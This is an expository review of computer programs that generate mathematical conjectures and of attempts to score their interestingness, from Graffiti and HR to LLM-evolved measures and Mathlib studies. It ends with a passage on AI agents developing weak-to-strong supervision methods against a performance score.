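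The model wrote 12,289 conjectures, of which 10,950 were valid Lean statements. A search for existing results left 4,130 of these, and Lean's automated proof tactic `aesop` failed to prove 3,776 of them. The search therefore removed far more statements (6,820) than the `aesop` test for triviality did (354).

These numbers are weak evidence of how many of the survivors are true. Unlike Graffiti, LeanConjecturer does not test a conjecture on examples before storing it. A false statement will always pass its triviality test, because `aesop` cannot prove something false. Onda and colleagues gave 192 of the program's topology conjectures to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, and allowed it 128 attempts at each. It proved 47 of them, and 50 after further training on such problems. The rest may be false or just too hard for that model. Onda and colleagues mainly wanted to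 produce practice problems for theorem provers, and a statement that simple tactics cannot prove can be useful for that even if no mathematician would care about it.

Testing only for counterexamples doesn't filter out trivial conjectures, because obvious truths pass easily. In *Mining Math Conjectures from LLMs*, Chuharski, Collins and Meringolo (2024) asked three language models for conjectures about a fairly new concept in group theory, along with code to look for counterexamples. The models gave 757 answers, 420 of them distinct. The code refuted 109 of these conjectures, failed to run for 271, and found no counterexample for 40. GPT-4 produced 25 of those 40, but the researchers thought its surviving conjectures were more obvious than those of the other two models. Today's models write much better code, but that wouldn't stop obvious truths from passing the tests.

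*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026) concludes that machines can now generate conjectures at scale, but people still have to check that they are not trivial.

### New information that nobody needs

The Dalmatian heuristic removes conjectures that are redundant relative to a particular database, so which conjectures it removes depends on what the database contains. In the work on domination, Larson and Van Cleemput's program conjectured that the domination number is at least 1 divided by the radius. This is trivial, since 1 divided by the radius is never more than 1 and the domination number is never less than 1. Yet it can pass the test. In a star, where one central point has a line to each of the others, the radius is 1, so a rival conjecture, the radius minus 1, gives 0, while the trivial one gives the correct value of 1.

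The mathematician Barry Mazur suggested putting known theorems into the store before the search begins, as a partial remedy. Larson and Van Cleemput did this for the independence number, so every new bound had to be better, for at least one graph, than the known bounds they had entered. This keeps the program from presenting those theorems, or weaker versions of them, as discoveries.

A conjecture can pass Graffiti's tests even if nobody needs the new bound. One of its geometry conjectures says that the line from a corner of a triangle to the opposite side that cuts the angle in half is never longer than the line from the same corner to the midpoint of that side. This conjecture passed the same tests as the ones about graphs, but Graffiti's geometry conjectures led to no research. Larson and Van Cleemput's explanation is that nobody was looking for bounds on those lengths, whereas the graph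 conjectures often concerned invariants that mathematicians already wanted to bound.

They met the same problem when they looked for conjectures related to the unproved Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by at most √x ln x. Their program began with one number and kept adding counterexamples. After 200 counterexamples, it had 71 conjectured bounds on the error, all of which had passed the Dalmatian heuristic. They stopped it there because no expert would give so many conjectures serious attention. They then asked for a bound no larger than √x ln x for every whole number from 3 to 1,000,000, and reported the three conjectures that met this condition.

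## Can interestingness be computed as a score?

Graffiti's filters either keep a conjecture or drop it, and they can leave more conjectures than any expert would study. A score would let a program rank the remaining conjectures and decide which ideas to develop next. In their survey, Colton and colleagues compared how five programs estimated interest: AM, Graffiti, HR, Susan Epstein's 1987 graph theory program GT, and a 1993 system by Rajiv Bagai and colleagues that proved that certain geometric diagrams cannot exist.

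### Six criteria

The measures in these programs fall under six criteria. Some apply to conjectures, some to concepts such as "prime number", and most to both.

- Plausibility: none of the program's stored examples contradicts the conjecture.
- Novelty: the concept or conjecture does not repeat an earlier one, and the conjecture does not follow easily from an earlier one.
- Surprisingness: the conjecture connects things that look unrelated, or the concept has a property that its parent concepts lack.
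- Applicability: the proportion of stored examples that satisfy the concept's definition. For a function, it is the proportion that the function accepts as inputs, and for a conjecture, the proportion that meet its conditions.
- Comprehensibility: the definition or statement is simple enough to understand.
- Utility: the concept or conjecture performs a task that the user has set, such as bounding a quantity the user cares about.

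Only applicability has a single formula, the fraction of a program's stored examples that fit a concept. If a program stores the whole numbers from 1 to 100, "prime" has an applicability of 0.25 because 25 of them are prime, and "even prime" has an applicability of 0.01 because only 2 fits. Each program estimated the other measures in its own way. To check the novelty of a conjecture that P and R together imply Q, for example, HR tried to prove that P alone or R alone implies Q. If either proof worked, HR kept the stronger result and dropped the original. Most of the programs threw away any conjecture that their data refuted, but AM tried to repair it, for example by changing "all primes are odd" to "all primes except 2 are odd".

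The list records what the designers of five programs chose to measure. Colton and colleagues did not investigate whether mathematicians judge their own work by the same criteria.

### One measure, opposite conclusions

The number 2 is the only even prime. Two programs that both use applicability might rate the concept "even prime" differently, one as dull because it has a single example and the other as interesting because of the conjecture that there are no others.

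The five programs differed in how they treated concepts with few or no examples. When AM or GT found few examples of a concept, it tried to generate more. If that failed, AM lowered the concept's rating and GT discarded it. If they found no examples at all, both programs conjectured that none exist, and one of AM's heuristics counted such conjectures as interesting. Bagai's system was built around concepts with no examples. Whenever it added a relation to a diagram, it conjectured that the new diagram was impossible. If it could prove this, it reported the theorem and discarded the concept. HR had a measure that favoured concepts with small tables of examples.

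So after choosing what to measure, a designer must still decide whether a high value is good or bad, and for what purpose. If there are several measures, the designer must also decide how much weight to give each one.

### How HR built and ranked concepts

HR left that last decision to its user. HR's first subject was finite groups. A group is a set with an operation, written *, that combines any two elements into an element of the set and obeys three rules. One rule requires an identity, an element that leaves every other element unchanged when combined with it. The hours 0 to 3 on a four-hour clock form a group under addition, where 2 + 3 = 1 and the identity is 0.

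In *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh describe how HR stored each concept as a table of examples. The table for the group operation has a row for each group G and each triple of its elements (a, b, c) with a\*b = c. A production rule turns one or two tables into a new one. One rule removes columns, another collects the rows that a table lacks, and others combine two tables or count rows. The paper describes eight such rules, and HR later had ten.

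Two steps are enough to build HR's most striking concept in group theory. The first keeps the triples for which both a\*b = c and b\*c = a, and the second counts them for each group:

f(G) = the number of triples (a, b, c) in G with a\*b = c and b\*c = a.

Replacing c with a\*b in the second equation gives b\*a\*b = a. If the order of multiplication doesn't matter in the group, this simplifies to b\*b = identity, and a can be anything. So f(G) is the number of elements in the group times the number of elements that give the identity when combined with themselves. On the four-hour clock, the elements that do this are 0 and 2, because 2 + 2 = 0, so f(G) = 4 × 2 = 8. In the only other group with four elements, every element combined with itself gives the identity, so f(G) = 4 × 4 = 16.

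The function therefore tells the two groups apart, although they are the same size. There are eight different groups with up to six elements, and f gives each a different value: 1, 4, 3, 8, 16, 5, 12 and 18. Colton and colleagues had asked HR for a function that could distinguish these groups and were surprised that such a simple one could. It stops working at eight elements, because an eight-hour clock gives 8 × 2 = 16, the same value as one of the smaller groups.

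HR had five measures for deciding which concepts to build on:

- Parsimony is higher when the concept's table is smaller.
- Simplicity, which the paper calls complexity, is higher when the concept took fewer steps to build.
- Novelty is higher when fewer other concepts sort the groups into the same categories.
- Invariance is the proportion of pairs of groups belonging in the same category that the concept puts together.
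- Discrimination is the proportion of pairs belonging in different categories that the concept separates.

The last two need a target classification from the user. If the target is to separate the eight small groups, group size separates 26 of the 28 pairs, and f separates all 28.

HR scaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and added them up using weights the user chose. Suppose one concept scores 0.9 for novelty and 0.3 for discrimination, while another scores 0.2 and 0.9. With equal weights, the first concept ranks higher, at 0.6 to 0.55. If discrimination gets three-quarters of the weight, the second ranks higher, at 0.725 to 0.45. Neither ranking is more correct, because a user who wants many new classifications needs the first and one who wants a particular classification needs the second. When two measures conflicted, Colton and colleagues often set the weight of one to zero.

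### How well HR's score worked

HR also rated concepts by the theorems about them. It passed its conjectures to Otter, a theorem prover, and used proof length as a sign of difficulty. It measured surprisingness by counting the concepts that went into one side of an equivalence but not the other.

Colton and colleagues tested this in nine two-hour sessions covering three kinds of algebra. In each algebra, they compared a search guided by the score with a random search and an exhaustive one. A concept's theorems determined 75% of its score, split equally between difficulty and surprisingness, and novelty made up the rest. The guided search produced the theorems with the longest average proofs in all three algebras, with an average of 13.6 in group theory compared with 8.8 for random search. But its theorems were less surprising than those from random search in all three algebras. In group theory,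 they averaged 1.7 for surprisingness, compared with 2.1 for random search. Colton and colleagues attribute this to the guided search concentrating on a few concepts while the random search explored more widely.

With only one session for each combination, small differences mean little. The longer proofs are also weak evidence of better mathematics, because the search optimized partly for proof length. The score also assigned a difficulty of zero to any conjecture HR could neither prove nor refute, although such conjectures are probably the hardest and most interesting. Colton and colleagues called this counter-intuitive but sensible as long as HR had few ways to settle open conjectures.

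HR did best in number theory, where it found 14 interesting sequences that were missing from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which then held more than 47,000. One was the sequence of numbers divisible by their number of divisors, such as 9, which has three divisors, and 12, which has six. Colton and colleagues named these numbers refactorable and thought they were new, but later learned that two mathematicians had defined them in 1990. Colton's team believed the other 13 sequences were new to mathematics.

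A sequence missing from the encyclopedia is not necessarily interesting. Colton points out in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* that defining a new concept in number theory is fairly easy, but mathematicians are unlikely to accept it as a discovery if it has no interesting provable properties and no obvious use. The encyclopedia required contributors to show that a sequence was interesting, so Colton and his colleagues also used HR to make conjectures about its sequences and proved some of them. These theorems are better evidence than HR's own scores that the sequences were worth having. One theorem states that if the divisors of a number add up to a prime, the number of divisors is also prime. For example, the divisors of 16 add up to 31, and there are five of them.

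Two later programs measured surprise by comparing a conjecture with chance. NumbersWithNames, which grew out of HR, ranks its conjectures about a sequence by how probable they would be if the sequence's numbers had been picked at random. HR3, a later version of HR, replaces the original data with random data of the same shape and checks whether a conjecture still holds. If it holds for all of, say, 100 random versions, it probably follows from how HR3 built the definitions rather than from anything about the subject. This removes tautologies, such as "A and B" being equivalent to "B and A".

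The method can also remove conjectures that are not tautologies but rest on very few examples. Colton, Ramezani and Llano, in *The HR3 Discovery System*, mention one about warm-blooded animals without legs. It was true of their data but applied only to the dolphin, so they did not mind losing it. They also admit that HR2, the previous version, did most of its work "to no avail", producing definitions and conjectures that nobody read. HR2 gave people far too much to read even though it used measures of interestingness to guide its search.

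### Where a measure acts and when it changes

Colton and colleagues classify measures by how they affect a search. A measure can prune the output, direct the search towards promising ideas, or define the search space so that the program never produces certain ideas. HR's complexity measure did all three at different times. GT pruned its output by discarding any supposed generalisation that applied to no more graphs than the original concept. AM's users directed the search by naming concepts they liked. GT's users could define the search space by choosing a concept that every conjecture had to mention.

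Not every measure can do all three jobs. To define the search space, a program has to exclude candidates before producing them. It can do this with complexity by stopping after a certain number of steps, but surprisingness is difficult to use this way because the program first has to find the connection that might be surprising.

The second classification separates immediate measures, which are calculated once, from evolving measures, which change as the theory grows. HR's complexity and surprisingness were immediate, as was Graffiti's Beagle filter. Evolving measures included novelty in HR, which fell whenever another concept sorted the groups in the same way, and interestingness in AM, which rose when AM found a new conjecture about the concept. Immediate measures are necessary for a first estimate, but Colton and colleagues call them fairly blunt. Evolving measures can take account of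 what the program has learned, but they also depend on which areas it has explored.

### The FERMAT experiment

All of these programs used measures that people had written. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to get a machine to write the measures. They built FERMAT, an environment modelled on HR. It has nine rules for producing definitions, four for producing conjectures, and a theorem prover. They compared measures by how well each guided a search for known mathematics.

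Each measure is a short Python program that takes a concept or conjecture, along with the theory so far, and returns a number. At each step, the search scores all the definitions in the theory and picks some, favouring high scores. It lists ways to develop them, tries a random selection, scores the results and keeps one, again favouring high scores. A run lasts 60 seconds and earns one point for each item it finds from a fixed list. The number theory list has 180 items, mostly from an introductory textbook. They range from basic properties of equality and divisibility to Goldbach's conjecture, and some are different routes to the same idea. Another list has 67 items about a finite field, a number system with 27 elements.

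The simplest baseline picked actions at random. Other baselines used measures modelled on HR's, either individually or in an equally weighted sum. Tsoukalas and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 64 measures, each in a single attempt.

They evolved further measures with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. In each of 64 rounds, they showed the model some of the best measures so far and asked it for a better one, which FERMAT then tested. This procedure is a version of FunSearch, an earlier method. Their own method, EvoAbstract, adds a step every eight rounds in which the model looks for useful pieces of code in the best measures and stores them in a library for later use.

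The table gives the average number of listed items found per run from three starting points. The bare start has only zero, equality and the operation of adding one. The arithmetic start also has addition, multiplication, divisibility and a few other concepts.

| Measure guiding the search | Bare start | Arithmetic start | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
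| Novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Parsimony | 4.94 | 4.85 | 2.56 |
| Applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Equal-weight sum | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Comprehensibility, which favours concepts built in few steps, was the best hand-written measure from every starting point. Combining it with the other measures at equal weights gave worse results. Equal weighting is a poor test of HR's approach, though, because HR's users were meant to choose weights to suit their aims.

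The novelty measure may also contain an error. HR's novelty score fell as more concepts shared a classification. The formula Tsoukalas and colleagues print for their version divides the number of items in the theory that have the same examples as the concept by the total number of items. In a theory of 100 items, a concept with unique examples would score 0.01, while each of 20 concepts with identical examples would score 0.20. HR would have ranked them the other way round. This may just be a misprint. If the code follows the printed formula, though, the search favoured duplicates, which would also have lowered the quality of the equal-weight sum, and the poor result for novelty is no evidence against HR's measure.

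From the arithmetic start, the evolved measures found more than twice as many items as any other measure. Their advantage from the bare start is less certain. Each evolution tried up to 128 measures in 16 runs each and kept the best, so luck played some part in which measure won. If single runs varied about as much as they did with comprehensibility (a standard deviation of 2.84), the formula for picking the best of many equal candidates implies that luck alone could raise the winner's average by up to 2.2 items. This assumes the published averages come from the same runs that decided the winner. Luck could therefore explain FunSearch's lead over comprehensibility from the bare start, which is only 2.0 items, but not its lead of almost 14 from the arithmetic start.

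It is also unclear whether EvoAbstract's library of code helped. EvoAbstract did slightly better than FunSearch when it started from arithmetic, but its four evolutions from that start varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.5 items. It did worse than FunSearch from the other two starting points. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the library sped up early progress but then held the model back, because the model kept reusing the same ideas.

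They used the same list to choose the winning measures and to score them, so the results show only that evolution can produce a measure good at finding the items on a particular list. They would have needed a held-out test to show that the measure recognises interesting mathematics in general.

### What the measures rewarded

The measures GPT-4o wrote in a single attempt failed because they tended to reward concepts that took many steps to build and had many connections to others. Both quantities grow as the theory grows, so a run that missed the listed items early on moved towards increasingly convoluted ones. The example measure that Tsoukalas and colleagues print has sensibly named parts, such as complexity, influence and specificity, and nothing in its code looks obviously wrong.

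The best EvoAbstract measure from the bare start is, like HR's, a weighted sum. It has ten parts, with weights set by evolution. One part, called uniqueness, counts the examples of a concept that are not also non-examples and divides by the number of examples plus one. Nothing can be both an example and a non-example of the same concept, so for a concept with n different examples, the result is always n/(n + 1). It depends only on how many examples the concept has, not on whether they are unique. The measure still outperformed the others, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a measure's parts do what their names suggest, though anyone can check this one because it is a readable program.

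The evolved measures also overvalued equality. A search needs equality at the beginning because many other definitions depend on it, but these measures kept scoring it highly long afterward. The search kept combining it with other concepts and filled the theory with redundant or vacuous statements. Tsoukalas and colleagues do not explain this, but a likely reason is that the measure from the bare start gives the most weight to influence, which rises with the number of items derived from a concept. Using equality would raise its influence, which would make the search more likely to use it again. Some of AM's rules created a similar feedback loop.

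This waste mattered because the important concepts came late. Runs that started from arithmetic and used the evolved measures reached powers and prime numbers. Many listed items depend on primes, but by the time a run had found primes, the theory was so large that the search seldom chose a useful way to develop them. The runs also found few of the listed conjectures, probably because there are fewer correct ways to state a conjecture than a definition.

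Gangloff objects that systems of this kind learn their measures from their own exploration, without regard to what people select. The objection does not fully apply to FERMAT, whose points came from a human-written textbook, but those points did not reflect how much anyone valued an item. A run earned one point for the fact that every number divides itself and would have earned the same for Goldbach's conjecture.

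## Do these scores agree with what mathematicians value?

An interestingness score is only a proxy, so researchers have to check it against what mathematicians value. They have judged conjecture-making programs by whether they rediscover known results, whether their output is new, whether it leads to publications, and whether it bears on questions mathematicians already ask.

Rediscovery is the easiest to measure, and FERMAT's designers used it as their test. But it gives no credit for anything new, and a designer who knows the results in advance can design the system to reach them. Novelty is necessary but worth little by itself because, as Larson points out, it is trivial to write a program that produces new statements. Yang, Poesia and colleagues make the same point in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) and could name no existing benchmark for interesting conjectures.

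Publications are easy to count but harder to interpret, because a mathematician may work on a conjecture for fun, as with a crossword puzzle, or because an unfamiliar concept offers plenty of easy results for a dissertation. It can also be unclear whether a program deserves credit for a conjecture. Larson found about 50 conjectures in papers on AutoGraphiX, a graph theory program by Gilles Caporossi and Pierre Hansen. The program may have produced only about 12 of them by itself, and in most cases it is unclear from the papers where the conjecture came from.

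### Relevance to existing questions

Larson therefore prefers relevance. He counts a statement as a research conjecture only if it is new and settling it would help with questions mathematicians already have. A new bound on the independence number qualifies, because graph theorists look for such bounds and can use them to speed up calculations. By this definition, Graffiti was the first program to make research conjectures, and AM made none. He leaves open whether HR made any, but notes that its designers never claimed its results would help answer an existing question.

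Larson attributes the difference to how the programs worked. Graffiti combined invariants that mathematicians already wanted to bound, so its inequalities were likely to be useful to somebody. AM, and HR when it ran without direction, explored concepts of their own. To contribute to an open problem, they would first have had to rediscover the concepts mathematicians use to state it. He thinks this could happen but would be the exception.

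The argument is partly circular, because if success means helping to answer existing questions, a program that ignores them will seldom succeed. Graffiti's publication record gives the argument some independent support. Fajtlowicz did not accept relevance as the explanation for his program's success, but Larson mentions this disagreement only in a footnote and doesn't give the reasons. Graffiti also differed from AM in its filters and in having a creator who sent its conjectures to specialists, and comparing a few programs cannot separate these causes.

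Relevance is also hard to automate, because a program would need information about which questions people are asking. Wang had already suggested two tests that a machine could apply: whether a short formula has only long proofs, and how often a theorem occurs in a large collection of proofs. Both tests apply to theorems, so a program cannot use them to choose which unproved statements are worth attempting.

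### Predicting which theorems people single out

Gangloff tested modern versions of both ideas on Mathlib, using 237,115 theorems written by people. He looked at three ways in which mathematicians single out a theorem:

- Marked: contributors list it as a main result in the documentation of its file (3,205 theorems).
- Listed: it appears on one of four curated lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems or the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
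- Named: its documentation calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" (1,684 theorems).

For each theorem, he computed 15 features that are available as soon as the theorem has a proof. They include the length of the statement, the ratio of proof length to statement length, and the dependency height (the length of the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem). Others measure how many subfields the proof draws on and how unexpected the statement's wording is to a language model. He fitted a weighted sum of the features to each group's choices and tested it on files he had left out of the fitting.

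He also had an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, rate each theorem's significance from 0 to 9. He hid the theorems' names because the names might have revealed which theorems were famous.

The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a theorem people singled out above one they did not. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. All comparisons are between theorems in the same subfield.

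| Method | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| LLM judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

Wang's idea about short statements with long proofs predicts moderately well, but no single feature does as well as the full set. Frequency of use is the weakest predictor, and adding it to the 15 features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. A program can therefore estimate a theorem's appeal without waiting to see how often it is used.

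The judge was given only the statement, which is less information than the features used. When Gangloff also gave it the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, it matched the features on marked and named theorems and beat them by 0.045 on the curated lists. He attributes this lead to the judge's information about which results people teach and survey, which cannot be computed from the theorem. Qwen2.5-32B dates from 2024, so the comparison may understate what current models can do.

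Even the combined score would leave a lot to read. Only about one in 74 of the theorems is marked as a main result. In a subfield with 10,000 unmarked theorems, an AUROC of 0.813 means that, on average, about 1,900 would rank above a main result.

### How much of the taste is shared

To find out whether the three groups value the same things, Gangloff fitted one set of shared weights to all of them, along with a small adjustment for each group. He then measured how much of each group's signal remained without its adjustment:

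share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the group's own weights − 0.5).

This share is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%, for marked theorems, 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named theorems. The shared weights raise the scores of theorems that have explicit hypotheses and whose proofs are long relative to the statement, rest on a long chain of earlier results and draw on several subfields. They lower the scores of theorems whose statements have wording to which a language model assigns low probability.

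These percentages overstate the agreement, because each group's choices helped to set the shared weights. Weights fitted only to named theorems reach an AUROC of 0.706 on marked theorems, or 73% of the signal by the same formula. The percentages also cover only what the 15 features can detect.

Fitting separate weights for each subfield did not improve the predictions, so these data showed no sign that algebraists and probabilists, for example, look for different features. Individual mathematicians did differ in their preferences, but these differences were small compared with the preferences they shared. For 500 prolific authors, Gangloff split each author's papers in half and estimated from each half how the author's preferences differed from the average. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with about 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field.

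### Other libraries and ordinary papers

The shared weights also predicted some of mathematicians' choices in two other formal libraries. In Metamath's main library, they predicted which theorems were on the list of 100 famous ones with an AUROC of 0.769, almost as well as weights fitted to that library (0.778). They did worse than chance (AUROC 0.416) on results whose names do not refer to a person. Most of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, which mathematicians named even though they lack the long proofs that raise scores under the shared weights.

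The features did much worse on ordinary papers. For 20,144 papers from 2010 to 2018, Gangloff tried to predict which results the authors had stated in their introductions. Features of the statement reached 0.529 and features of the proof 0.626, while the judge reached 0.669. This task is harder because it compares a paper's main theorem with other theorems in the same paper. Informal proofs also omit many of the results they depend on, so some of the best features from Mathlib were missing.

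The judge did not seem to be relying on its memory of the papers, because it reached 0.702 on 1,418 papers that appeared after its release. But when Gangloff tried to predict which results later papers would cite, whether a result was in the introduction and whether the authors called it a theorem or a lemma gave an AUROC of 0.625, compared with 0.601 for the features and judge together.

### Close variants and new definitions

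A program that builds on its best ideas must constantly choose between similar versions of a statement. To test this choice, Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants of theorems that people had singled out. He kept the variants that a program could prove, which left 1,467 groups, typically with six candidates each. A random choice would pick the original theorem in 21% of the groups.

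With all the features, a newly fitted score picked the real theorem in 55% of the groups. Nearly all of this success came from features that measured how predictable a statement was to a language model that had read the preceding part of the file. Contributors write that text to lead up to the real theorem, so it reveals which statement is real. Without these features, the score was right in 33% of the groups, about the same as the judge's 34%.

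Even the remaining gain may have little to do with what mathematicians value, because the score mostly reflected how the language model writes variants. Gangloff refitted the score with one kind of variant left out at a time, removed the features that directly revealed how a variant had been made, and then tested the score on the omitted kind. In pairs of a real theorem and a variant, it ranked the real theorem higher 55% of the time against weaker versions and 56% against generalisations, where chance is 50%, but only 16% of the time against special cases.

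New definitions are also hard to judge, which matters because AM and HR spent much of their time inventing concepts. Mathlib's contributors mark 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main definitions. The features available at the start predicted which definitions were marked with an AUROC of 0.609, and the judge did little better than chance at 0.549. Later use was the best predictor, at 0.677.

The form of a definition does not show how useful it will become. Gangloff tried to predict which of 7,577 definitions in Mathlib in July 2024 would be among the most used in a later version. Once he accounted for how much people were already using each definition, its other features did not improve the prediction. He suggests that a program should keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by what it helps to prove.

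### Does being singled out mean being interesting?

The whole study depends on an assumption about how people choose. If I(x) is how interesting a group finds theorem x, Gangloff assumes that

probability that the group singles out x = F(I(x)),

where F is an increasing function. He lists several reasons why this may fail. A famous author's theorem gets more attention than an equally interesting one by somebody unknown. Lecturers choose some results because they are easy to teach, and authors cite some technical lemmas only because their proofs need them. An interesting result can also go unnoticed in a paper that few people read.

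Gangloff argues that these distortions affect different groups, so they are unlikely to explain a pattern that appears in all of them. That is reasonable for fame and teaching, but less convincing for dependency height, one of the best predictors. The other theorems in a file usually lead up to its main result, so the main result tends to depend on a longer chain of theorems even if nobody finds it interesting. Gangloff checked whether a theorem's position in its file explained his results, and found that position added almost nothing to the other features. But that could be because dependency height already contains much of the same information.

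The groups also choose different theorems. The overlap he reports implies that only about 230 of the 1,684 named theorems are marked as main results. Some files may not list their main results, but naming a theorem and listing it in the documentation clearly do not mean the same thing. The study provides good evidence about which theorems people put forward, but weaker evidence about which ones they find interesting.

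Asking people directly avoids this problem. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) had 63 people with college mathematics experience rate competition problems for interest and difficulty, and gave the same task to 12 language models. The models' average ratings of interest agreed fairly well with people's. The R², a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across the models, compared with 0.72 between two halves of the human group.

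The models' ratings of interest followed difficulty much more closely than people's did. The R² between a person's ratings of interest and difficulty averaged 0.47, but for the reasoning models it was 0.9 or higher. Most models also failed to reproduce the range of human opinion, although a mixture of several models came close. Mishra and colleagues used only 18 problems, all far from research mathematics. Still, their result is a reason for caution about Gangloff's scores, since a long proof and a long chain of earlier results are also signs of difficulty.

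### A score based on famous conjectures

Five of the 15 features in the Mathlib study, including dependency height, can be computed only from a proof, so the full set cannot be used to score conjectures. Das proposes a score that works without a proof and applies it to 78 conjectures about prime numbers generated by HypothesiX, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5. The score is meant to measure one part of the Birch test, a proposed standard for machine discoveries named after the mathematician Bryan Birch. To pass, a machine must find, without human intervention, a concrete mathematical structure important enough to start new research.

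Das began with 18 well-known problems about primes that were open at the time, and rated each from 1 to 10 on six features:

- equivalent formulations and strong consequences
- the strength of the axioms and methods that a proof would need
- known results related to the conjecture
- how easily a computer can check particular cases
- results that assume the conjecture is true
- links to established hard problems

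The six ratings form a vector θ. If μ is the average vector of the 18 problems and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the ratings vary together, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a conjecture from the average is

d² = (θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ).

The score is the proportion of the reference problems that are no farther from the average than the conjecture is. The Riemann hypothesis scores 1 because Das fixed it there. Chowla's conjecture scores 0, although Das says it is widely considered harder and deeper than the Riemann hypothesis. This is because the score measures how unusual a conjecture's ratings are. Unusually low ratings increase the distance from the average just as unusually high ones do, so a high score does not show that a conjecture is deep.

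New conjectures have no ratings, so the method estimates their ratings by averaging those of the 18 famous problems, giving most weight to problems with similar wording and estimated features. Any statement about primes therefore gets its ratings from famous problems, even if it is easy or false. One of HypothesiX's conjectures received 7.06 out of 10 for the strength of the methods needed to prove it, but Das proves it in less than a page of the same paper.

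The paper's main example, a conjecture that received 8.16 on the same feature, is false. It proposes an upper limit on the number of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) up to a number x. Choose a number Q that is divisible by 6 and by no square larger than 1, and group the primes up to x by their remainders when divided by Q. For each pair of remainders that differ by 2 and share no prime factor with Q, take the smaller of the two counts. The conjecture is that, for any such Q and any x ≥ 7, the number of twin prime pairs is at most the sum of these smaller counts plus 2.

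Take Q = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2310 and x = 13. The only prime up to 13 that does not divide Q is 13, and it has no partner, so the sum is 0 and the limit is 2. But there are three pairs of twin primes up to 13: 3 and 5, 5 and 7, and 11 and 13. Das had tested only Q = 30 and Q = 210 and thought the conjecture was probably true, but suggested that if it failed, the added 2 might be too small for larger Q. A quick search for counterexamples, like the one Graffiti ran on every candidate, would have found this counterexample if its stored cases had included Q = 2310.

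The paper also quotes figures on repeated conjectures, but these are for the earlier system by Chuharski and colleagues and don't measure how often HypothesiX repeats itself.

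## What happens when alignment research agents are given a score to raise?

Formulas for interestingness only partly match mathematicians' choices, and no experiment can settle whether a theorem is interesting. Some alignment problems allow a more direct score, because a researcher can train a model and measure whether its behaviour improves. In two studies from 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme gave agents such a score and let them raise it as far as they could.

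### Learning from a weaker teacher

The first study, which Wen and colleagues published in April, was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people, with the weak model in the role of the people. A strong model that only copies the weak model's labels will also copy its mistakes, so a good method has to draw out abilities the strong model already has.

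The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. In the main task, they had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the teacher's accuracy, c is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and s is its accuracy after training with the method being tested. If w is 60% and c is 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

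Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Their best method reached 0.97, almost as good as training on correct labels. The run cost about $18,000.

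The comparison favours the agents in two ways. Wen and colleagues only tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents' 0.97 is also the best of many scores on a test they could use without limit. Luck can inflate such a score, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. Wen and colleagues describe five other methods from the agents, with scores between 0.62 and 0.93. One, which scored 0.75, trained the student only on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the student's own internal grouping of similar examples.

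### Trying the methods elsewhere

Transfer to other data is better evidence than the score itself. Wen and colleagues took two ideas the agents had developed on chat data and applied them to checking mathematical answers and computer code. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic, the best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice the result of the best human-tuned method. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

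The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and data on which chat answers people found helpful. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences, and corrects the labels accordingly. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues found that the model's preferences on the production data were too weak for the method to correct many labels, and suspect a better way of eliciting them might have helped.

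Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78. If they are right, the method that scored 0.97 is still untested at production scale.

### Ten alignment failures

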